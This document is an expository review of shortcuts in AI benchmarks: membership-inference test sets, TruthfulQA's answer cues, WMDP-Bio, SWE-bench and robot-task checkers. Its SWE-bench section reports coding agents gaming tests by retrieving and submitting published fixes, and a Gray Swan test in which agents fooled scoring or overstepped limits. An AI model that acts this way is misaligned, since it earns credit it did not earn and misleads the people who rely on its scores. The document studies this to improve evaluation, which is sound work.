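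Stronger attacks also help, but they require a lot of computation. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, trained many reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random subsets of a web collection. By comparing a target model with these, they detected membership better than chance. In practical settings, however, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and they found that many decisions about individual texts were no more stable than a coin flip because they depended on randomness in training.

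Detection also depends on the kind of text. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality, until a blind classifier did no better than chance (0.50). Over nine kinds of training data for the OLMo 2 models, the best attack was Zlib, one of the oldest, with an average AUC of 0.68. Ordinary web text was hard to detect, but school maths problems from GSM8K were easy. Five of the better attacks had AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00 on these problems with the newer OLMo 3 models. Detection may therefore work better for benchmark makers who suspect a leak than for publishers of web articles.

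The weaker results in OLMo-Detect need some caution because it included only 150 members and 150 non-members from the main web collection, too few for a blind classifier to detect a slight mismatch in vocabulary. Shi and colleagues also made a version without the matching, and on web pages about mathematics one attack's AUC rose by 0.29 while Zlib's fell by 0.31. A mismatch between the groups can therefore hide a real signal as well as create a false one.

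A publisher may not need an answer for every article. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes membership of a single text as close to undetectable, but testing a whole collection at once as a much easier problem. The reason is that chance errors average out. If the scores follow a normal curve and the texts are independent, then averaging over *n* texts turns an AUC of *A* for single texts into

AUC for the collection = Φ(√*n* · Φ⁻¹(*A*))

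where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. An AUC of 0.52 becomes 0.69 with 100 texts and 0.94 with 1,000. But the same formula applies to a shortcut. A difference in age or style that gives a blind classifier 0.52 on single articles would also give it 0.94 on a thousand, so a test of whole collections needs an even cleaner comparison group.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues also argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that the attacks can still work on language models, but they attribute most apparent successes to badly designed experiments.

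### New attacks on the old benchmarks

Researchers still published results on date-based benchmarks in 2026, two years after the audits. In August, Sun and Cai reported AUCs of 0.953 to 0.983 on WikiMIA for the better version of their attack, well above the nine attacks they compared it with. All nine query a language model, so the comparison lacks a blind baseline such as the bag of words, which gets 0.99. Sun and Cai's attack also trains a classifier on 80% of WikiMIA's labelled texts, so it could learn what the probabilities look like for recent events, which would be hard for a model to predict even if membership left no trace.

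*Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) tests a new attack on WikiMIA and also on the random split from Duan and colleagues, which is better practice. It then introduces WikiMIA-25 for recent commercial models, following the method of an earlier update that again used old Wikipedia articles as members and new ones as non-members. This choice is understandable because outsiders have no random split for these models, but they can still run a blind baseline.

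Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem and try to avoid it in *G-Drift MIA*. They turned WikiMIA passages into questions and answers and trained three models further on the members, so the membership labels for this stage are certain. Their attack reached AUCs of 0.960 to 0.9998. However, the non-members were questions about events after the models' original training data, or questions with a wrong answer substituted, so an attack could separate them from the members by detecting recent or false statements. Testing the attack on the models before the further training would help to settle whether it does this, since any success then could not come from what the models learned in that training.

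## If a shortcut exists, did the models use it?

Researchers could test whether membership attacks had used the shortcut by rerunning them on a cleaner split. The evidence is less direct for language models' past scores on multiple-choice tests, because the models could read the questions as well as look for clues in the options. Two AI safety benchmarks show that the existence of a shortcut can be poor evidence that models used it. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. WMDP-Bio tests whether they know biology that could help someone cause harm.

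### The odd one out

TruthfulQA, published in 2021, has 817 questions that models were meant to answer in their own words, so it includes several versions of the true and false answers to help graders recognise a response. It also has a multiple-choice form, in which one true answer usually appears with four or five false ones. Many of the false options paraphrase each other, which can give the true one away.

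One question is about whether water can turn into wine. One option is no, and the other three are versions of yes: a general one, one about miracles and one about Jesus. If either of the two specific options were right, the general yes would be right too, which is impossible in a question with a single right answer. That leaves the general yes and the no, which is the odd one out among the four options.

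In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, the AI researcher Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) turned these tricks into a decision tree that could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the question. Turner went through 256 of the questions by hand and noted, for each one, which options remain after dropping every option that implies another, and which option stands out from the rest. The tree follows whichever rule leaves fewer options and guesses among them. Random guessing scores 22.4% on these questions, and always choosing the odd one out scores 73%. The best published model result at the time was 80.8%.

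The 79.6% score requires applying both rules as well as Turner did by hand. It may also be slightly too high because of a logical flaw in the labelling that another researcher, Alex Cloud, later pointed out. When Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, applied the rules without seeing the question, the tree scored 66.6%.

### What the two-option comparison could miss

TruthfulQA's creators responded in January 2025 with a version that has only two options per question, so there is no odd one out. They picked each false answer by hand to express the misconception, and kept it similar to the true answer in format and length where they could. They found that models performed very similarly on the old and new versions. Nearly all the models did slightly better with two options, but if the extra options had contained useful hints, capable models should have done better with more of them. The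 creators concluded that models had not exploited the weakness much and that past results were "likely valid". They still recommended the new version because future models might exploit the weakness in the old one.

Their argument has a gap, because guessing is easier with two options. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses the rest. It scores 69% on the old form and 80% on the two-option form. If it instead applies the odd-one-out rule to a third of the questions it doesn't know, and the rule works 73% of the time, its old score rises to 76%. That is seven points too high, but still below its score on the two-option form. The model would have to apply the rule to about 55% of the questions it doesn't know for the two scores to match.

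Correcting both scores for guessing with Cohen's kappa would show the difference. In this example, the honest guesser gets 0.60 on both versions, while the model that uses the rule gets 0.69 on the old one and 0.60 on the new one. The creators' comparison was probably a little more sensitive than the example suggests, since a model that can't identify the true answer will often choose the misconception and score below 50% on those questions.

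A better reason to trust the oldest results is that the creators' original code computes the probability of each answer separately and takes the highest, so a model can't compare the options to find the odd one out. Giving models all the options at once became common only later.

Results from models that learned from the benchmark are more doubtful. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 95.5% on TruthfulQA with 256 worked examples from the benchmark in its prompt. The examples may have taught it what right answers tend to look like, but they may also have taught it to expect trick questions.

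The comparison also could not detect a shortcut that both versions share. They draw on the same set of reference answers, so a model that had learned how TruthfulQA's true answers usually sound would benefit equally in both.

### Telling true from false by style

*Judging by the Cover* found such a giveaway in the 790 pairs of the two-option version. Its classifier receives one answer at a time, without the question, and uses six features: whether the answer opens with a negation, the number of negations, the amount of hedging, the word count, the average word length, and the variety of words. It labels 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and its AUC is 0.715.

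Negation provides most of the signal. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, and the word "nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, the AUC falls to 0.592. The pattern arises because the truth about a superstition is often that nothing happens. A model that simply prefers negative answers would look more truthful than it is, even though negation is arguably a fair clue here.

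A language model can extract more than this from the options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, to choose between the two answers without seeing the question. It reached 83% on pairs it had not trained on. This figure reflects knowledge as well as style, because many of the answers are complete statements. A model that knows Napoleon was of average height can pick the right answer about his height without the question.

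To see how models succeed without the question, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models only the options from three other benchmarks and read samples of the written reasoning. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Some of the reasoning relied on shallow cues, such as choosing the "messiest" number, but models more often recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to guess the missing question. When they guessed the question on ARC, the guess matched the original in 83% of the successful cases and 9% of the failures. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, although these samples passed three standard checks. Success without the question is therefore weak evidence that a model used a shortcut. The six features are stronger evidence because they contain no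 facts about the world.

### Pruning 790 pairs to 476

*Judging by the Cover* then removes the pairs that do most to make the classifier work. For every pair it computes

pair score = sum of |weight| × |gap|

The weight measures how strongly the classifier relies on a feature. The gap is the difference between the true and false answers on that feature, in standard deviations. The sum covers only the features on which the pair leans the same way as the whole dataset. A pair will score high if only its true answer starts with "No". If only the false answer does, the negation feature adds nothing to the score, and the pair is likely to stay in the dataset and offset some of the others.

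The procedure deletes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier, recomputes all the scores and repeats until the AUC is 0.53 or lower. It then goes back through the deleted pairs and restores any that keep the AUC within the limit, 89 in all. On the remaining 476 pairs, the classifier has an AUC of 0.528 and an accuracy of 52.2%. Retraining at every step is necessary, because deleting pairs in the order of their initial scores never brought the AUC below 0.583.

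The pruning changed the mix of topics. It kept 78 of the 100 pairs in the largest category, general misconceptions, but only 6 of the 22 on superstitions and 3 of the 16 on nutrition. The procedure targets only these six features, so the cleaned set still contains some giveaways, and a model like Chandak and colleagues' may still score above chance.

If some models had relied on the cues much more than others, removing the cues should have changed the models' ranking. *Judging by the Cover* scored 14 open models on the full and cleaned sets, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.915. Random subsets of 476 pairs had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full set, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the cleaned set. Cleaning may have changed the ranking slightly more than random deletion does, but the difference is within the range of chance.

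This is only partly reassuring, because most of the 14 models are small and old, and they differ so much in ability that their order is easy to preserve. A cue that helped every model equally also wouldn't show up in the correlation.

### When classifiers learn from the pairs

The cues made a clear difference when researchers used TruthfulQA as training data. *Judging by the Cover* tested this with 131 new pairs that reverse the cues. In a pair about juice cleanses, the true answer is a short, flat statement that healthy organs remove toxins. The false answer opens with "Nothing", includes a hedge and is about twice as long, but claims that the cleanses work.

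Nine classifiers, each built on a different language model, learned to tell true answers from false ones using all 790 pairs, 476 random pairs or the 476 cleaned pairs. The table shows how often they chose the true answer on the reversed pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

| Underlying model | All 790 pairs (%) | 476 random pairs (%) | 476 cleaned pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7 | 24.2 | 45.0 |
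| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7 | 40.4 | 63.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5 | 33.2 | 58.0 |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8 | 45.6 | 73.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8 | 49.2 | 57.3 |
| Average of all nine | 48.6 | 42.9 | 58.5 |

The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B preferred the false answer in nearly three quarters of the reversed pairs after training on the full data, so it had learned to rely on the style. Training on the cleaned pairs raised the scores of eight of the nine classifiers, five of them by more than chance would explain. The smaller amount of data doesn't explain the gains, since the random subsets produced lower scores than the full set. On 131 other pairs with no deliberate pattern in the wording, the average score barely changed, from 62.9% with the full data to 60.6% with the cleaned data.

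The reversed pairs are an extreme test. A language model wrote them from instructions that specified the number of negations and hedges, and few real false statements look like that. Even the classifier that uses only the six features got every one of them wrong after training on the cleaned data, so a faint leftover preference is enough to fail the test. The result still shows that a method trained on the original pairs can learn their style instead of whether a statement is true.

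Researchers have developed methods for making models more truthful partly on TruthfulQA. Some of these methods, which adjust a model's word choices or internal activations while it writes, had reported gains of 10 to 30 points on base models. Sun (2026) found that such gains shrink substantially under stricter controls, including training the methods on different data. On the full benchmark, no method that works on individual words produced a statistically significant improvement. Shortcuts can't explain all of the shrinkage, because newer models already score 61% to 76% without these methods and have less room to improve. Still, the creators' phrase "likely valid" fits the scores of finished models better than the gains of methods trained on TruthfulQA.

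### A benchmark where low scores are the goal

WMDP-Bio contains 1,273 four-option biology questions, which are harmless but serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Researchers often use them to check that a safeguard has made a model ignorant, so a score near 25%, the chance level, is a success. If a model can answer correctly without the knowledge, the safeguard looks weaker than it is. A shortcut here can therefore understate progress, rather than overstate it as on other benchmarks.

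In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out documents about sensitive biology. They encountered a shortcut in the WMDP-Bio benchmark, where always choosing the longest option scores 46%. They therefore gave three other models the answer options without the questions, and these models scored 50% to 55%. All three answered the same 405 questions correctly, or 31.8% of the benchmark, when about 20 would be expected by chance. O'Brien and colleagues removed these questions and called the remaining 868 WMDP-Bio Robust.

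The strong filter removes every training document that contains at least two terms from a blocklist. The weak filter uses the same rule for most of training, but in the last phase a classifier can override the blocklist.

| Model | All 1,273 questions (%) | 405 shortcut questions (%) | 868 robust questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
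| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |

On the full benchmark, the model with the weak filter scores 16 points above chance, so it looks as if the filter failed to remove much of the knowledge. On the robust questions it scores only 9 points above chance, so the shortcut made the filtered models look more knowledgeable than they were.

However, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models was smaller on the robust questions than on all the questions. It narrowed from 11.6 points to 9.3 for the weak filter and from 12.9 to 8.5 for the strong filter. The weak filter removed 42% of the unfiltered model's above-chance score on all the questions and 51% on the robust ones, while the strong filter removed 46% and 47%. The robust subset corrects the estimate of how much knowledge is left, but adds little information about how much each filter removed.

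On the 405 shortcut questions, leaving biology out of the training data lowered scores by 17 points with the weak filter and 24 with the strong one, which is half of what the unfiltered model had above chance. Scores should hardly have changed if these questions required only test-taking tricks, so the unfiltered model was probably using real knowledge on many of them. The three screening models also know biology and can recognise a true statement among false ones, so the screen removed questions they could answer from knowledge as well as questions with a giveaway.

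Having seen fewer exam questions does not explain why the model with the weak filter did worse than the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues trained both on almost 99,000 further multiple-choice documents, and both improved by about 2 points on the robust questions, which left the gap between them about the same.

They also tested the models without showing any options, by comparing the probability of each of the four answers on its own. On the 1,076 questions that allow this, the unfiltered model scored 36.3%, the weak filter 26.8% and the strong filter 24.4%, which is about chance. Some of the 34.7% that the strongly filtered model scored on the robust questions may therefore have come from comparing options. But this format is harder for every model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a standard open model, scored 64.6% on the robust questions and 46.3% without options, so the format could also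 fail to detect knowledge that a model still has.

The shortcut mattered much less for comparing ordinary models. O'Brien and colleagues tested their own unfiltered model and six other open models. Each scored 8 to 10 points lower on the robust questions than on the full benchmark, and the ranking of the seven did not change. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) still compares a new model with three others on all 1,273 questions, of which Llama 4 Maverick scored highest, at 86.4%. Even if Maverick got all 405 shortcut questions right, it must have answered about 80% of the rest correctly, so the shortcut alone cannot explain its score.

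### The same options, different models

A screen like the one behind WMDP-Bio Robust can find only the shortcuts that its screening models can use. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, applied a similar screen to 11,990 questions from the exam for Ukrainian appeal judges, removing those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer from the options alone. When shown only the options for the remaining questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, slightly below chance, and GPT-5.6, a much stronger model, scored 51.5%.

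Most models could not do this. Ovcharov tested eighteen models that were not used in the screening and corrected their scores for any habit of favouring one position, such as option A. Only four kept a sizeable advantage over guessing. Without the correction, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% by choosing A on 92% of the questions, because A was right more often than the other options. WMDP-Bio Robust is probably adequate for O'Brien and colleagues' own models, which are much weaker than the three they used for screening, but it may not be adequate for a frontier model.

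Even GPT-5.6's score of 51.5% came from a test that showed it only the options. To find out what a model does when it can also read the question, researchers can pair two questions with the same options but different right answers. A model that ignores the question will choose the same option both times and get at most one right. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) built a contrast set for this purpose from existing benchmarks. Chandak and colleagues cite it for the point that a model given both the question and the options does not necessarily exploit such shortcuts.

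## What happens when the shortcut lies in the test environment?

Researchers had to infer from the scores whether models had used the shortcuts in TruthfulQA and WMDP-Bio, because a model that picks one of four options leaves little trace of how it chose. An AI agent leaves a log of everything it did, so when it passes a test without solving the task, people can often see this in the log, close the loophole and run the agent again.

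### Faults that someone has already fixed

SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks made from real faults in software projects. An agent receives a description of a fault and the code from before the developers fixed it, and has to fix it. The grader then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen and gives credit only if all of them pass. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks that engineers had screened. A year later the data company Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks in four languages, 731 of them public. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) calls the new set "contamination-resistant", meaning that models were unlikely to have trained on the answers. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026).

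The developers had already published a fix for each of these faults, though, and keeping the fixes out of the training data doesn't help if an agent can reach them during the test. Some agents copied them and submitted them as their answers. A copied fix passes the tests, so it gets full credit.

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, measured the effect in June 2026. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the company had an AI agent read the logs of 731 runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, Max. The agent judged that the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of the successful runs. Cursor then removed the projects' histories and blocked nearly all internet access. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.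 Hyrax (2026), a software company that summarised the study, puts the losses of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at about one point each.

Cursor sells Composer, so it has a stake in these figures. They are more believable because Composer lost the most. But Jain also recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench, and the result supports that recommendation.

The 63% doesn't mean that Opus 4.8 couldn't solve those tasks. Runs with a retrieved fix contributed about 55 of its 87.1 points (0.63 × 87.1), but sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14. If its other successes held up, it solved about three quarters of those tasks when it could no longer look up the answer. Marking every retrieved fix as wrong would have given it about 32%, which would be as misleading as the 87%.

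### How much of the gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 is left?

Opus 4.8 lost 14.1 points on Pro and Opus 4.6 lost less than one, so the newer model's lead shrank by at least 13 points. Jain gives full scores only for a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks. The table shows six of the 18 combinations of model and effort setting.

| Model (effort setting) | Open (%) | Sealed (%) | Rank, open | Rank, sealed |
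|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2 | 82.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8 | 80.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0 | 75.2 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8 | 74.4 | 11 | 13 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3 | 76.1 | 15 | 8 |

Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 fell from 14.8 points to 6.0, and its advantage in failures shrank from 63% fewer to 25% fewer. The standard error of a score on 300 tasks is a little over two points, so the 6-point lead is probably real, but Opus 4.8's 1.6-point difference from Opus 4.7 in the sealed runs could easily be chance. Composer dropped from ninth place to last.

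Sealing the environment also shrank the benefit of extra effort. Moving Opus 4.8 from the "high" setting to "max" added 8.1 points in the open environment and 2.8 in the sealed one. Much of the gain in the open environment probably came from searching longer rather than thinking longer.

Sealing also removes material that programmers have honest reasons to use, since Cursor's agents could not read a project's older history or look up documentation online. Opus 4.6 is a rough control because it worked under the same restrictions and lost almost nothing, though a newer model may also be better at using such material honestly. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) provides a cleaner test because it removed only the project history from after the task's starting point, which no honest solver would have. None of the eight models tested on Multilingual scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi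 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Removing access to the answers can therefore produce drops about as large as Cursor's on these tasks, even when agents keep their ordinary tools.

An agent in a sealed environment can also waste time looking for a fix that it can't reach. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) quotes the log of an agent that remembered a published fix, looked for a copy and found none. The size of a drop depends on the instructions as well as on the model. Jain notes that attempts to retrieve the answer became more common when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping.

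Sealing can also leave an error in the other direction, because it cannot remove what a model learned in training. A newer model may have trained on more of the published fixes, in which case part of its remaining lead is memory. In a footnote quoted in ddxgz's *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 holds after excluding problems with signs of memorisation. As ddxgz complains, Anthropic did not identify those problems or give the score without them.

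### Sealed scores from other groups

Cursor's result for Opus 4.6 is the least certain part of this comparison. When a team at Amazon removed the later history from Pro's test environments, Opus 4.6 fell from 57.5% to 50.6%, Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.7 points and GPT-5.4 lost 3.3 (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*). An audit by Datacurve, which has its own coding benchmark, also suggests that Opus 4.6 looked up answers. Datacurve found that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each read the stored answer in over 12% of the Pro runs it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*.

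The disagreement may come from Amazon and Cursor using different prompts and different *scaffolds*, the programs that pass a model's commands to the computer and return the results. Either could change how often a model looks for the fix. If Opus 4.6 loses about 7 points when the test environment is sealed, the gain to Opus 4.8 shrinks by about 7 points instead of 13 or 14.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit separate from the government's CAISI, hid the projects' histories and blocked the main site that hosts their code. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives 56.7% for Opus 4.6, above the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with CAIS's plain scaffold and 54.7% with OpenAI's own, both below the reported 57.7%. For the smallest version, GPT-5.4-nano, the choice of scaffold changed the score by almost 15 points, slightly more than Opus 4.8 lost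 from sealing in Cursor's study. CAIS did not run the same scaffolds in an open environment, so its figures can't show how much of any difference is due to sealing. It also warns that its fixes may be incomplete.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's published gain. CodingFleet's *SWE-bench Pro Explained* lists Opus 4.8 at 69.2% on Pro, about 16 points above Anthropic's 53.4% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 scored higher in Cursor's sealed runs, at 73.0%, so the gain there would be about 20 points if Opus 4.6 scored near 53% under the same conditions. There is good evidence that an open environment can inflate a gain, but Cursor's rerun is not evidence that the published gain was too large.

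Models released since then have scored higher still. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*, checked in September 2026, lists developers' figures of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 80.0% for Claude Fable 5. Without a matched sealed run, nobody can tell how much of such a score comes from retrieved fixes. Jain had concluded that newer models exploit tests more than older ones, but that trend may have reversed at OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a test by the safety firm Gray Swan, which gave agents opportunities to fool the scoring system or overstep limits in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. However, the scenarios were not software repairs.

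Other benchmark makers now run paired tests or seal their environments from the start. *GameLogicBench* (2026) tested five agent set-ups on tasks taken from existing projects, with and without an open network. Four of the five retrieved the original source code, and all four scored higher with the network open. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes runs without network access or later project history, and the maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed that history from their own test environments.

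### Tasks that reject correct repairs

SWE-bench also has flawed tasks, a problem separate from looking up answers. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it would stop reporting scores on Verified, and recommended Pro instead. Engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve reliably in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In one task, the tests require a function name that the task description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails.

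Five months later OpenAI estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken too, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. An automated review with human checks flagged 200 of the 731 tasks, and experienced engineers flagged 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the full set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

Broken tasks and retrieved answers bias scores in opposite directions. Copying the fix inflates an agent's score with credit it didn't earn, while an unreasonable test lowers the score by rejecting a correct repair. Correcting the tasks should therefore raise scores, as it did in FrontierMath, and sealing the environment should lower them.

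Suppose a quarter of the tasks are broken and reject every honest repair. An older model can repair 70% of the sound tasks and never looks anything up. A newer model can repair 80% of the sound tasks, and in an open environment it retrieves the fix for half of the sound tasks and half of the broken ones.

| Version of the test | Older model (%) | Newer model (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open environment, broken tasks | 52.5 | 80 | 27.5 |
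| Sealed environment, broken tasks | 52.5 | 60 | 7.5 |
| Sealed environment, corrected tasks | 70 | 80 | 10 |

The newer model's 80% score in the open environment matches its true ability because the two errors cancel, but the measured gain is nearly three times the true gain. Sealing the environment, with no other correction, makes the measured gain slightly too small.

The faults also interact, because a model that has seen the published fix knows which name the tests require. A leak therefore helps most on tasks where honest repairs fail the tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning drew on knowledge of a later release of the software. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce fixes or task details from memory. It concluded that progress on Verified no longer reflected real progress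 in programming. That conclusion is plausible, since the best score had risen by only six points in the previous six months and 31 tasks make up about six points. But OpenAI did not measure how many such tasks earlier models had solved, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from them.

Some broken tasks in Pro can raise scores, because their tests check too little and incomplete repairs pass. This was the main problem in 4.1% of tasks according to OpenAI's automated review and in 9.4% according to the engineers. Subtracting these from the totals for broken tasks leaves 23% to 25% of tasks where the fault probably works against an honest agent. An agent that never saw the answers should therefore struggle to score much above 75%, though it can sometimes exceed that limit by guessing an unstated requirement from the surrounding code. The separate audit's estimate would make the limit 76%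 to 85%. Cursor's open score of 87.1% for Opus 4.8 is above that range, and its sealed score of 73.0% is below it. The 89.9% for Opus 5.5 is also above it, which is a good reason for a sealed rerun.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found models copying known solutions and then dropped Pro from its rankings before OpenAI's July audit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

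### Robots that became faster and better

In robot control, an unexpected gain led researchers to faults in the test environment. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Several methods speed up such a model by approximating part of its computation, and the ones in the study ran 1.5 to 2.6 times as fast as the original. On some simulated tasks they also succeeded more often than the original, although they add no skill and would be expected to match it at best.

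Chen and colleagues plotted the paths of the robot and objects against the region that the grading program, or *checker*, counts as a success. They found 22 bugs and four design flaws in seven benchmarks. The table compares the original model with the fastest method, DP-Cache-Fast, before and after the repairs.

| Task | Fault | Original model (%) | DP-Cache-Fast (%) | Original model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
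| Place a shoe on a mat | Checker accepts only one direction for the toe | 65, then 74 | 68, then 69 | −3, then 5 |
| Put bottles in a bin | A bottle that rolls off the table can count | 24, then 24 | 26, then 22 | −2, then 2 |
| Hit a block with a hammer | Hammer weighs 1 gram | 79, then 27 | 87, then 19 | −8, then 8 |
| Place a fan | Objects too light | 40, then 38 | 61, then 33 | −21, then 5 |
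| Select a drink | A dropped carton can count | 35, then 31 | 17, then 12 | 18, then 19 |
| Select a mahjong tile | Instruction leaves out a requirement | 18, then 35 | 7, then 17 | 11, then 18 |

The original model overtook the faster method on four of these tasks and extended its lead on the other two. As with the software tasks, the faults caused both false rejections and false passes. The checker rejected valid shoe placements, mostly by the original model, and accepted bottles that the faster methods had knocked off the table.

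Some of the shifts are small enough to be due to chance. The whole-number percentages suggest about 100 attempts per task, so each score could have a chance error of up to five points. Chen and colleagues also started from tasks where the faster methods looked too good, and a lucky lead tends to shrink in a rerun. But when they changed only the checker, they could score the same recorded attempts twice, so luck in a new set of attempts would not explain the difference. They also checked tasks without suspicious gains, such as the last two in the table.

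One repair raised scores greatly but barely changed the gaps between methods. On a group of tasks from the benchmark LIBERO-PRO, every method scored below 1% before the repair and between 52% and 54% after it. Chen and colleagues point out that the original model moved from last to first, but it leads by less than a point.

Correcting the weights made the hammer task much harder for every method. Because the models had learned to move objects that were too light, Chen and colleagues retrained the original model with realistic weights for the fan task. Its success rate rose from 38% to 53%, and DP-Cache-Fast's rose from 33% to 45%. The original model now led by 8 points, whereas it had trailed by 21 on the old benchmark. DP-Cache-Fast still runs about two and a half times as fast, but on this task its speed comes with a lower success rate, which the old scores did not show.

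## How can removing a shortcut be told apart from making the test harder?

When researchers gave the one-gram hammer in the robot benchmark a realistic weight, the original model's success rate on that task fell from 79% to 27%. The light hammer had inflated the old score, but a heavier hammer is also harder to use, and the two scores alone don't show how much each effect contributed to the drop. Most revisions have the same problem, because items that contain a shortcut are often easier in other ways. On ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues could correct for difficulty because they had measured how easily people recognised each picture. Few benchmarks have such a measure, so researchers rely on control runs that leave out either the shortcut or the change in difficulty.

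### Training a model on the questions alone

VSI-Bench has 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes. A model has to count objects, for example, or estimate their size. Researchers usually check such a benchmark with a blind test, in which a model answers without seeing the images or videos. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that this test measures what a model can already guess but misses patterns in the benchmark that a model would first have to learn. More than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2". In CV-Bench, a similar benchmark with still images, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them.

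Brown and colleagues therefore train a shortcut-only baseline on the test itself. They divide the questions into five parts, train the language model Qwen2-7B on the text and answers of four parts, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this for each part. The model never sees a picture and never trains on a question it has to answer. The table shows the model's scores before and after this training.

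| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the other questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

MMMU is a set of knowledge-heavy questions from many disciplines. GPT-4o gets 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions right without the images, but Qwen2-7B learned nothing useful from the other questions. GPT-4o's correct answers without the images therefore probably come from general knowledge rather than patterns in the test.

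MMStar consists of questions chosen because they need the image. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on MMStar (24.2) as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5), so an ordinary blind test would have shown little difference between the two benchmarks. Training then added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

The trained score measures how exposed a benchmark is to shortcuts, not how much any published model benefited from them, because no model under evaluation is trained on four fifths of the answers. But a model can learn the same patterns from other questions made with the same templates.

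### Deleting the same number of questions at random

Brown and colleagues then built VSI-Bench-Debiased. For each question type, they wrote rules to remove questions whose answers are easy to guess from the statistics of the test. For instance, nearly all the dishwashers are about 90 cm long, so a model can give a dishwasher's size without using the video. The rules removed 2,768 questions, or 54% of the test.

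They tested LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that answers questions about videos, before and after training it on 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates.

| LLaVA-Video-7B | Original, with video | Original, without video | Debiased, with video | Debiased, without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 20.3 |
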